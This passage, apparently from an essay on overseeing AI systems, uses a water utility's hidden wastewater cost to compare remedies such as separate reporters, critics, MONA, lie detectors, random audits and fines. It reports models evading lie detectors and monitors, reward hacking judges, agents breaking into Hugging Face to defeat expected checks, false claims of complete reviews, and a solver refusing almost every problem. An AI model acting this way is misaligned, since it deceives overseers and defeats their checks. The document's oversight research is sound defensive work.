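The utility could also have a separate reporter describe the system's plans, instead of the system itself. If the reporter isn't rewarded for a high rating, training no longer encourages it to leave things out.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested a version of this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers added a second role to the model, an *observer* that answers questions about what the assistant has done or would do. They trained the observer only for accuracy, checking its answers against the assistant's behavior. In one exercise, the assistant followed a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the assistant's behavior without seeing the instruction. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim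 when the user asked, but the observer correctly answered that the assistant hadn't run it.

The researchers compared ways of detecting misbehavior such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Having a more capable model read the transcript | 0.828 |
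| Training the assistant on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Training the assistant to report accurately on itself | 0.877 |
| Training a separate observer | 0.907 |

Most of the improvement over simply asking came from rewarding accuracy. Separating the two roles added only 0.03. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored just 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's internal computation.

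These results cover a single model and yes-or-no questions, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of free-form answers, which are closer to the descriptions a utility needs.

Sharing a network also has risks. Training the observer changed the assistant enough to raise the score for simply asking it from 0.776 to 0.892. Approval training of the assistant could plausibly corrupt the observer in the same way. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. It trained the smaller Qwen3-8B to report whether a hint would change its answer, and the model's reports tracked later changes in its behavior even though the training examples stayed the same. But a model's behavior can change without any pressure to conceal it, so this doesn't show that a reporter would withstand approval training.

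Even with a separate reporter, the system can gain by choosing plans whose costs the reporter tends to miss. The reporter also can't help with an unmodeled cost unless it has information the system lacks, such as the sewage works' own records.

### Paying for explanations

Another approach is to give the system a bonus when it discloses costs itself. Disclosure can still lower the rating by more than the bonus, so Saunders suggested having the reviewer rate each plan before reading its explanation, but with everything learned from earlier explanations. The reviewer then gives the bonus only for new information.

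If the bonus is 2, the first time the system proposes B, it earns 7 without an explanation and 9 with one. The next time, the reviewer knows about the sewage works, so B gets 4 and repeating the explanation earns no bonus. A's 6 is now the higher score. The first rating of B is too high, but it only affects training. The utility can still read the explanation and reject the plan.

The reviewer learns more from a general explanation. "Anything dissolved in the pipes ends up in the wastewater" exposes a whole class of plans, rather than just one, as "this additive will cost the sewage works 6" does. Saunders acknowledges that training would be difficult, since each kind of explanation earns the bonus only once. A system may also learn to exploit a cost before it can explain it, and some costs may have no general explanation.

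The scheme also requires training to treat each proposal separately. Over four months, a system that proposes B every month and never explains it earns 28, while one that explains B in the first month and then proposes A earns 9 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 27. Training on the four-month total would therefore favor the system that never explains B.

A bonus can't extract information that doesn't exist, but it could help with rewarded ignorance by giving the system a reason to run a wastewater simulation that is likely to reveal something new.

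### Training a critic against the system

Developers can train a critic that is rewarded for exposing a system's omissions, instead of rewarding the system for exposing them itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is a form of RLHF with an AI judge instead of people. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve hard math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. The same model learned both roles. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

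Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the right answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a utility has no answer key and couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

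The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from making more detailed arguments. An objection about wastewater chemistry might well need more than 150 words.

A critic can also help a judge when no training is involved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests of five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, judges with a critic accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many of the right ones as before. The critic didn't help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and its input made judges much less likely to check the answer themselves. Five pairs are too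 few to establish a rule, but it would be sensible for the utility to try a critic on plans with known costs first, and to have reviewers check its objections against the discharge data.

In both studies, the judge could see the whole problem. A critic needs different data or expertise to find a cost that the system never modeled. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, an early proposal, suggested rewarding a system for varying its actions so that it couldn't settle on a few bad ones that look good. One reply raised a similar limit, which is that a helper model can't penalize only the bad actions if it can't tell them from good ones.

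### Rewarding each step on a forecast

Some ways of hiding a cost take several proposals. Suppose the system proposes in March that the utility stop sampling its wastewater. The saving is small, and the reviewer values the change at −0.4 because of the lost information. In June, the system proposes B. With the samples, the reviewer would have known about the pollution and given B a 4, but without them the reviewer gives it a 7. If training rewards the total, the March proposal earns −0.4 plus the 3 points it adds in June, or 2.6.

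*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevents the June rating from rewarding the March proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards step *i* with the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with *a*ᵢ, the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

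*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

The March proposal then earns −0.4. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but easy tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

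MONA does not help when concealment takes only one step. Omitting the sewage works from B's description raises the rating of that same proposal, so the gain of 3 remains. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with other methods. They also note a loss in performance, since the system won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

MONA conflicts with hindsight feedback because its forecast must not depend on what actually happens. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the copy. They concluded that forecasts would be safer than hindsight for very capable future systems. Whether the utility should use hindsight probably depends on who controls the measurement. The utility can reasonably train on a bill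 that the sewage works calculates independently, but not on readings from sensors that the system helped to choose.

Much also depends on the quality of the forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small simulation in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect forecasts eliminated it and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. When Heath used forecasts from a trained model instead, the agent still did not use the trick, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs were very short, so longer training might have produced better results.

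MONA makes unmodeled costs harder to correct. If nobody foresaw the expense at the sewage works, the forecast leaves it out, and training never uses the bill that would have revealed it.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Once a check affects the reward, training favors proposals that pass it. Those proposals may have fewer hidden costs, or they may have hidden costs that the check doesn't catch.

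Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured both outcomes. They used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and built the training labels so that an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction *d* of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

This is less than telling the truth earns whenever *d* is above one third. But a model that finds the lies the detector misses can still earn 2 for each of them.

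Training against a lie detector always rewards evading it, but models don't always learn to do so. When models were trained by trying out their own answers, some ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting behavior. Models trained on a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

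The utility example shows how misleading a check can become. Suppose 30% of the system's drafts of B omit the cost, and a check catches 90% of these omissions. Drafts with a caught omission are rated 4, the same as honest drafts, and those with a missed omission are rated 7. If each round of training multiplies a draft's probability by *e* raised to half its rating, the shares change as follows.

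| Rounds of training | Honest drafts | Omissions the check catches | Omissions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 17% | 38% |

The utility would see detected omissions fall by more than a third while the true number of omissions nearly doubled. A penalty for detected omissions would make them even rarer, but it wouldn't reduce the reward for undetected ones.

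Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Their loan experiment seems to be an example, since the model learned to use nationality while almost never triggering a monitor that penalized any mention of it. But in one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid its use of nationality. The monitor may therefore have contributed little to the hiding in this experiment.

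Which checks to keep out of training depends on how easily a system could pass them without improving its plans. A measured bill from the sewage works is fairly safe to train on, because the simplest way to lower it is usually to pollute less. Lie detectors, probes and questions to a reporter rely on signs of concealment, and removing those signs may be easier for a system than ceasing to conceal. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against rewarding an assistant based on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer. Lie detectors also can't find a cost that the system doesn't know about, but a chemist's test can, whether or not its results are used in training.

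A check can influence training even if it never enters the reward. If a developer trains ten versions of a system and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms, the check has helped to select the system. This pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but it builds up if the developer selects this way for every release. The utility could ask the developer to reserve at least one check for the final decision on whether to use the system. If that check raises an alarm, the developer should find the cause rather than retrain until the alarm stops, which would turn the check into another training signal.

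## Auditing a sample of approved proposals

An *audit* is a check thorough enough to establish what a plan will really cost, so its results are safer to train on than a lie detector's. An audit might take engineers and sewage works staff several weeks, so the utility can't audit every plan. But it can audit a few approved plans at random, correct their ratings, and penalize any hidden costs. If the system can't tell which plans the utility will pick, random audits lower the average reward for hiding a cost in any of them.

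### How large the fine has to be

Suppose the utility audits each approved plan with probability *p*. An audit replaces the judged value with the true value and subtracts a fine *F* if the description left out a cost. Option B with its cost hidden earns 7 without an audit and 4 − *F* with one, so its average reward is

7(1 − *p*) + *p*(4 − *F*) = 7 − *p*(3 + *F*).

Option A earns 6 with or without an audit, so hiding B's cost beats proposing A only while *p*(3 + *F*) is below 1. To make hiding the cost worse than proposing A, the fine must exceed 47 if the utility audits 2% of plans, but only 2 if it audits 20%.

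The fine at a 2% audit rate is so large because it has to offset the gains from many omissions that nobody checks. Over 50 proposals, hiding B's cost gains 50 points compared with proposing A, and the utility audits one of the 50 on average. Correcting that proposal's rating removes 3 points, so the fine has to remove the other 47.

When B is the only plan available, an honest description earns 4, and hiding the cost pays while *p*(3 + *F*) is below 3.

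| Share of plans audited | Fine needed to make A beat a hidden B | Fine needed to make an honest B beat a hidden B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 147 |
| 5% | 17 | 57 |
| 10% | 7 | 27 |
| 20% | 2 | 12 |
| 33% | 0 | 6 |

A fine that stops the system from choosing B over A may therefore be far too small to make it describe B honestly. If the utility has bought a finished system, fines will have no effect unless the developer trains the system on them.

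### Trading frequency for severity

Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain, or the offense will remain profitable. Where an offense suggests a habit, he wanted the punishment to outweigh the profit from similar offenses that had probably gone undetected. The fine of 47 similarly outweighs the profit from omissions that nobody audits.

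In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker asked which combination of certainty and severity of punishment costs society least. Catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine mostly moves money between people. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to reduce the chance of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine to match. The same holds for offenders who dislike risk, since a rare, heavy fine deters them even more.

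Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that found this pattern. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe.

An algorithm that maximizes average reward resembles Becker's offender who cares only about the average outcome, and an AI system can't go bankrupt. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* therefore proposes checks that almost always fail to detect a forbidden action. The overseer needs only a method that detects the action with a probability above zero, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability. In Saunders's example, a system writes an essay using a library too large for the overseer to read. The overseer compares the essay with a few random books from the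 library and imposes a huge penalty if the system has copied from one of them.

The utility could use this method even without knowing where a cost might fall. For each plan, an auditor could pick one of the city's 200 budgets at random and work out how the plan would affect it. If the hidden cost falls on a single budget, the auditor will find it 0.5% of the time, and a fine above 197 would make A the better choice. Saunders assumes that at least one of the possible checks would reveal the offense and that the system correctly anticipates the penalty. The overseer also has to estimate the chance of detection, though an estimate that is too low still deters actions the system knows are forbidden.

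### An experiment with equal expected fines

Wang and colleagues tested whether rare, severe audits work as well as frequent, mild ones. They used their Qwen system with the Qwen reward model, and took the average score of the two stronger reward models as a proxy for true quality. An audit replaced the training reward with this average. If the original reward had been too high by more than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted *F* times the excess. They varied the audit probability *p* and the penalty *F* while keeping *p* · *F* at 1. If only the expected fine mattered, every combination would have worked equally well.

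The audits fed the stronger models' scores into training, so those scores were no longer a neutral measure of the results. Two Gemma 4 language models instead compared the trained system's answers with the starting system's answers on 300 requests. Each training run covered about 307,000 answers, so auditing 2% of them meant about 6,000 audits. The last column below shows the improvement over training without audits, divided by the number of audits.

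| Answers audited | *F* | Trained system preferred | Gain per thousand audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | None |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.10 points |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.28 points |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.08 points |
| 5%, correction only | 0 | 68.0% | 0.09 points |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 0.26 points |
| 100%, correction only | 0 | 75.7% | 0.03 points |

At equal expected fines, each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the preference for the trained system by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. But nearly all of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added only half a percentage point, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that very rare audits work poorly than that very frequent audits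 are worthwhile.

The fines themselves seem to have mattered. At an audit rate of 5%, correcting the rewards improved the result by 1.4 points without a fine and by 4.3 points with one.

The targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. They produced the best result of any partial audit, but they required more audits than planned because the share of answers that met this criterion grew from 5% to 8.2% as the system changed. Per audit, they were no more effective than random audits at 5%. Random selection is also harder to predict, and predictable audit rules weaken deterrence.

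Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between rare and frequent audits to noise. At a 2% audit rate, a few answers with very large fines dominated the training updates. In the corrosion example, suppose *p*(3 + *F*) is 2, so that a hidden B earns 5 on average and A earns 6. With audits at 2%, the fine is 97, and a hidden B usually earns 7 but occasionally earns −93. It takes about 780 such proposals for their average to be two standard errors below 6, compared with about 64 when audits are at 20% and the fine is 7.

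The number of audits is similar in both cases, at about 16 and 13. Unlike Becker's offender, who already knows the odds, a system in training has to learn them from the fines it receives, so the utility can't reduce the number of audits much by lowering the audit rate. Capping the effect of any single fine would reduce the noise but also the deterrence. If training capped the fine of 97 at 10, a 2% audit rate would lower B's average reward by only 0.26.

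The experiment used one small system with 1.7 billion parameters and at most three runs per condition. Its audits used other reward models to compare ordinary chat answers, and these models were given the same text as the model they were correcting. An audit at the utility would add facts from outside the text, such as discharge measurements. The results are useful for deciding how often to audit and how heavily to fine, but they don't show how well audits would uncover hidden costs.

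### Agents that can conceal evidence

A more capable system may respond to audits it has only read about. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyze an agent that understands the odds of an audit and can hide what it has done. They prove that rare audits can deter every such agent if three conditions hold.

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
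- The agent can't learn in advance what the audit will check.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

If agents can erase the evidence and lose less by doing so than they gain from the violation, no audit rate or fine will deter all of them. This is another reason to rely on records the system can't change, such as the sewage works' own measurements.

The third condition matters most when the system has nothing good to propose. Suppose every available plan would do more harm than good, but the system could make one look worth 7. If proposing nothing earns 0 and an audit can at worst reduce the rating to 0, the system never loses by hiding the harm. One solution is a fine that takes the reward below 0. Another is to reward an honest report that no plan is worthwhile. If that report earns 5, auditing 30% of plans is enough even without the fine, because the misleading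 plan earns only 4.9 on average.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse for them than giving up. Many agents already had the answers but kept attacking, because a published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the answers, and they looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The prospect of an audit changed the agents' behavior, but much of the change was an attempt to hide what they had done.

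The analysis also predicts that agents who still break the rules under stronger auditing will hide their violations better, so an audit may catch a smaller share of them. If the utility's audits find fewer hidden costs each year, there may be fewer to find, or the auditors may be missing more. The utility can test its auditors by planting known costs in some plans, although these may be easier to find than costs a system has learned to hide.

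Auditors also need a reason to keep checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that solves problems and an auditor that decides whether to check its answers. Suppose the utility's auditor earns 10 for each hidden cost found and spends 1 on each audit. The auditor gains from auditing only if more than 10% of plans have a hidden cost. If the share falls below that, the auditor stops checking, and hiding a cost becomes profitable again.

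In this model, the two sides balance when 10% of plans have a hidden cost, whatever the size of the fine. A larger fine only lowers the audit rate at the balance point, from 20% with a fine of 2 to 2% with a fine of 47. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards of both sides during training. On programming problems, this reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The utility could more simply fix the audit rate in advance and pay auditors for each audit, whether or not they find anything.

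### Audits and unmodeled costs

Audits can also reveal costs that nobody had modeled, and a larger fine can't replace more audits for this purpose. Suppose the utility approves 100 plans a year, 10% of them have an unmodeled cost, and an audit finds 80% of such costs. The chance of finding at least one is 15% if the utility audits two plans and 81% if it audits 20. Once it finds such a cost, it can check all its other plans for the same one, including plans it never audited.

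A fine does nothing to make an unforeseeable cost foreseeable. If training includes such fines, it can only push the system away from the kinds of plan that led to them, which may be worth having. Suppose new types of treatment get an average rating of 6.8, and three in ten turn out to have a cost of 1 that nobody could have predicted. They are worth 6.5 on average, which is more than A's 6. Now suppose the utility audits 20% of plans and sets the fine at 13, just enough to make an honest description of B pay. The new treatments then earn

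6.8 − 0.3 · 0.2 · (1 + 13) = 5.96,

and training favors A. If the audits had only corrected the ratings, the new treatments would have earned 6.74 and training would still have favored them.

Saunders recognizes this problem in his own proposal. A system that can't read the whole library might copy an existing argument by accident. This is more likely when it writes about Shakespeare than about an obscure blog post, so it will prefer the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. The penalty also favors actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty to each action's chance of detection, but acknowledges that this chance is hard to estimate.

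The caution can go much further. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, it eventually declined to answer almost every problem. A utility's system that proposes only relining may be similarly overcautious.

Fining the system only for costs it knew about would reward ignorance, since a cost it never discovers can't lead to a fine. A better rule would also fine the system for skipping a check that the utility had told it to make. Courts draw a similar distinction between *strict liability*, under which people pay for any harm they cause, and *negligence*, under which they pay only if they failed to take proper care. In *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024) compare the two rules for harms that nobody was initially aware of. They argue that negligence has an important advantage because setting a standard of care spreads awareness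 of the newly discovered risk. After an audit uncovers the cost at the sewage works, the utility can add a wastewater simulation to the standard and fine the system for plans that omit it. This works only if the system receives the new standard in its instructions or training.

Auditors can also miss hidden costs in the plans they check. If they detect only half, auditing 20% of plans deters no better than perfect audits of 10%, and the fine needed to make A beat a hidden B rises from 2 to 7. If they can't detect a particular cost at all, no fine will deter the system from hiding it. For example, a chemist who tests only wastewater won't discover damage to customers' boilers, however many plans she audits. The utility should therefore vary what its auditors look for as well as which plans they check.

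## Choosing remedies when the cause is unknown

Most plans never go through an audit. The reviewer usually has only a description that lists no serious cost, and doesn't know whether the system found none, never looked, or found one and left it out. Economists have studied the same problem with company managers, who may keep quiet because they know nothing or because they have bad news.

### Ignorance and withheld bad news

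If investors know that a manager is informed, the manager can't hide bad news by staying silent. Investors take silence to mean the news is poor, so any manager with better news than they assume gains by speaking up. Investors then assume even worse news from the managers who are still silent, and this continues until only those with the worst news have nothing to gain by speaking.

In practice managers do withhold information, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered an explanation. Investors can't be sure that a manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for an ignorant one. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, modeled the result, in which managers disclose good news and withhold the rest. As Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, set out the model,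 investors value a silent firm at

P(informed | silence) · (average withheld value) + P(uninformed | silence) · (overall average).

An informed manager discloses any value above this figure. Suppose an AI system's plans are worth anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and the system knows a plan's value with probability *p*. It then withholds values below

10 · √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

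This threshold is 3.9 if *p* is 60% and 1.8 if *p* is 95%. A better-informed system withholds less because the reviewer knows how well informed it is and rates its silence lower.

The utility's reviewer makes no such adjustment and allows 3 for unlisted costs regardless of what the system knows. A system may also have learned its habits from other people's ratings. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) found that even managers don't follow a single threshold, since they volunteer a good deal of bad news in their earnings forecasts. The utility therefore needs its own estimate of how often the system omits what it knows.

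### How likely a cost is after a silent report

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 proposals have a serious cost, and the system has modeled 120 of those costs. If it reports all 120, the other 880 proposals list no serious cost, but 80 of them have one. A proposal that lists no serious cost then has about a 9% chance of having one. If the system always omits serious costs, none of the 1,000 proposals lists one, so the chance stays at 20%.

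If there is a 30% chance that the utility has the omitting system, it can expect 916 silent reports, 116 of them (about 13%) with a serious cost. The system knew of 36 of those costs, so if one of the 116 surfaces, there is a 31% chance that the system knew of it.

| | System models 60% of serious costs | System models 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious cost after silence, honest system | 9% | 1% |
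| Same, system that always omits | 20% | 20% |
| Same, 30% chance that it omits | 13% | 8% |
| Chance that the system knew of a cost that surfaces | 31% | 85% |

Better forecasting makes it much more reassuring when an honest system reports no costs, but not when a system omits the costs it foresees. Better forecasting also makes each surprise, meaning an unreported cost that appears later, stronger evidence of omission. If both systems model 60% of costs, one that always omits them produces surprises 2.5 times as often as an honest one, and if both model 95%, 20 times as often.

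If *m* is the share of costs the system models and *o* is the chance that it omits a cost it has modeled, the chance that it knew of a cost that surfaces is

*om* / (1 − *m* + *om*).

The overall frequency of serious costs cancels out, so the utility doesn't need to know it. But *m* has to describe the kind of cost that surfaced. If a system models 95% of engineering costs but only 10% of costs that fall on other organizations, the chance that it had modeled the cost to the sewage works is 3%, not 85%. The prior suspicion also matters, because lowering *o* from 30% to 1% reduces the 85% to 16%.

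The formula also assumes that concealed costs are discovered as often as unmodeled ones. If they are discovered half as often, the 31% becomes 18%. But more concealed costs would then remain undiscovered, so the lower figure would not justify less caution.

### Do more capable systems omit less?

The comparison in the table holds *o* at 30% as forecasting improves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this assumption. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the models' recorded actions to see which files each model had read. A file counted as read if the model had seen even one line found nowhere else.

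The model left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. It admitted the gap in only 19.6% of these incomplete reviews, falsely claimed to have covered everything in 52.8%, and didn't mention the gap in the other 27.5%. Of all the reports that admitted no gap, 63% came from incomplete reviews. That is close to the 68% rate across all reviews, so the absence of a warning was almost no evidence that the model had read every file.

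In the two model families that Smyth and colleagues compared, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Requiring the models to delegate work to helper agents led to more complete reviews, but for every model, at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. OpenAI had earlier rewarded its model o3 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

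An unread file differs from a known cost. The researchers also made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and the experiment doesn't show that approval training caused the behavior. But it gives the utility no reason to assume that a system will report more candidly as its forecasts improve.

Some false reports are easy to prevent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose software tools failed made up a value or an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Adding one sentence that named a failure state the agent could report cut this dishonesty by about a factor of ten. The utility's form could likewise offer "not checked" as an answer separate from "checked, none found." Someone still has to verify any "checked, none found" answer from the session log.

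### When it pays not to look

A duty to report bad news can discourage people from looking for it. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) showed that people have more reason to gather information before a sale if they may keep it to themselves. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) extended the analysis to firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Fewer firms investigate when disclosure is mandatory, because they can't publish a good result but keep quiet about a bad one, as they could if disclosure were voluntary.

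This example presents rewarded ignorance as an economic result. Suppose the system is considering a new additive that is worth 10 if it is harmless and 4 if it pollutes, and the two are equally likely. A wastewater simulation would show which is true. The reviewer values an additive with no listed cost at 7, and option A, worth 6, is also available.

| Rule | Average reward if the system runs the simulation | If it doesn't | Resulting true value |
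|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide a bad result, and a clean one earns 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 7 |
| It must report a bad result, and a clean one earns 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| It must report a bad result, and a clean one earns only 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 7 |
| The actual bill determines the reward | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the system does whatever earns more. Under the third rule, it skips the simulation because a clean result earns it nothing extra and a bad result forces it to fall back on option A. The utility can correct this by giving credit for a clean result, as in the second rule.

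The simulation is worth 1.5 points to the system under the first rule, which lets it hide bad results, and 1 point under the second. If training also penalized long sessions, and running the simulation added a 1.2-point penalty, the system would run it only under the first rule and would then use the result to hide the polluting additives. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either kind of rule can be better overall.

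They also find that the choice between the rules doesn't matter under strict liability. Because the firm pays for any harm, buyers no longer need the information, and the firm can't gain by hiding it. The fourth rule works similarly, as long as the bill arrives before the utility sets the reward.

Making a system more honest may not help if it controls what it learns. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2023) models an adviser who can secretly choose what to find out but has limited freedom to misreport it. If the adviser can prove some good news, it reveals everything it has learned and influences the decision only by choosing what not to learn. A system trained never to misstate a result might likewise stop running simulations. In the model, the listener does best when only conclusive good news is credible, which gives the adviser a reason to learn everything. For the utility, that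 would mean giving credit for a clean discharge test but none for a report of "probably harmless."

A skipped check can be a warning sign. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) describes a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations. If the law requires sellers to disclose what a survey finds, the homeowner may avoid having one done, so that buyers can't tell the house from others with a lower risk. The paper considers a rule that requires disclosure only after the contract is signed. This rule discourages investigation less than one that requires disclosure beforehand. Questioning the system after fixing the rating has a similar advantage, but only if the answers are never used in later training.

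### Remedies that interfere with each other

If a utility adopts every remedy at once because it doesn't know the cause, some of them can work badly together. Suppose it requires a long impact assessment for each cost a system reports, then brings in a second system to report on the same plans. The assessments make reporting costly. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show that an additional reporter can make the existing one less forthcoming when reporting is costly, though it can have the opposite effect when concealment is costly.

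A reporter that wants the plan approved and has mildly good evidence may stay silent if disclosing it is burdensome, letting the reviewer think slightly worse of the plan than the evidence justifies. A second reporter makes silence more attractive, because it will probably bring the reviewer closer to the truth without any burden on the first.

When concealment carries a penalty, a reporter that would do equally well by disclosing or hiding its evidence has mildly bad evidence. If it stays silent, the reviewer overrates the plan. A second reporter will probably correct that overestimate, so hiding the evidence is no longer worth the penalty.

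In the first case, the reviewer can be worse off with two reporters than with one, even if the reporters want opposite decisions. If messages carry no burden either way, each reporter behaves as it would alone. These results assume that the reporters have separate evidence and anticipate each other's behavior, and trained systems may anticipate each other only roughly. Still, it makes sense for the utility to reduce the burden of reporting before it adds reporters.

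If extra reviewers' ratings are used in training, the AI can learn to game those ratings too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with another model checking its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models that had no part in the training then judged the same answers.

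With a weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger checker, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger checker thus greatly reduced undeserved credit but didn't eliminate it.

The stronger checker couldn't make up for what the list left out. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, hiring better reviewers would do little about wastewater if the utility's form had no line for it.

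Keeping some reviewers out of training helps, as it does with other checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading each answer twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the system is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

### Which remedies suit both causes

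| Remedy | If nobody modeled the cost | If the system learned to conceal it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not checked" as a permitted answer | Shows where to look | Helps little | It becomes a routine disclaimer |
| More data and better forecasting | Works if the data covers the cost | Doesn't help | Reviewers trust silence too much |
| Outside search and physical tests | Works | Works | Expensive to do for every plan |
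| Small, reversible trial | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Training on the results favors late costs |
| Questions after the rating is fixed | Help little | Often help | Using the answers in training discourages looking |
| Ratings based on an independent bill | Work if the cost appears in time | Work if the cost appears in time | Late costs still pay |
| Random audits that correct ratings | Find some costs | Reduce the reward for hiding | Rare audits find little |
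| Fines for omitted costs | Don't help | Deter omission | They discourage new plans or, if they cover only known costs, looking |
| Critic rewarded during training | Helps only with new information | Helps | The system learns what the critic misses |
| Plans from another source | Help if others have already used the plans | Avoid this system's habits | The source may have habits of its own |

Outside tests, reversible trials, independent bills and random audits help with both causes, so the utility can start with them before it knows which cause it faces. Fines and more data each address only one cause, and choosing the wrong one can waste months.

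### What to do before approval

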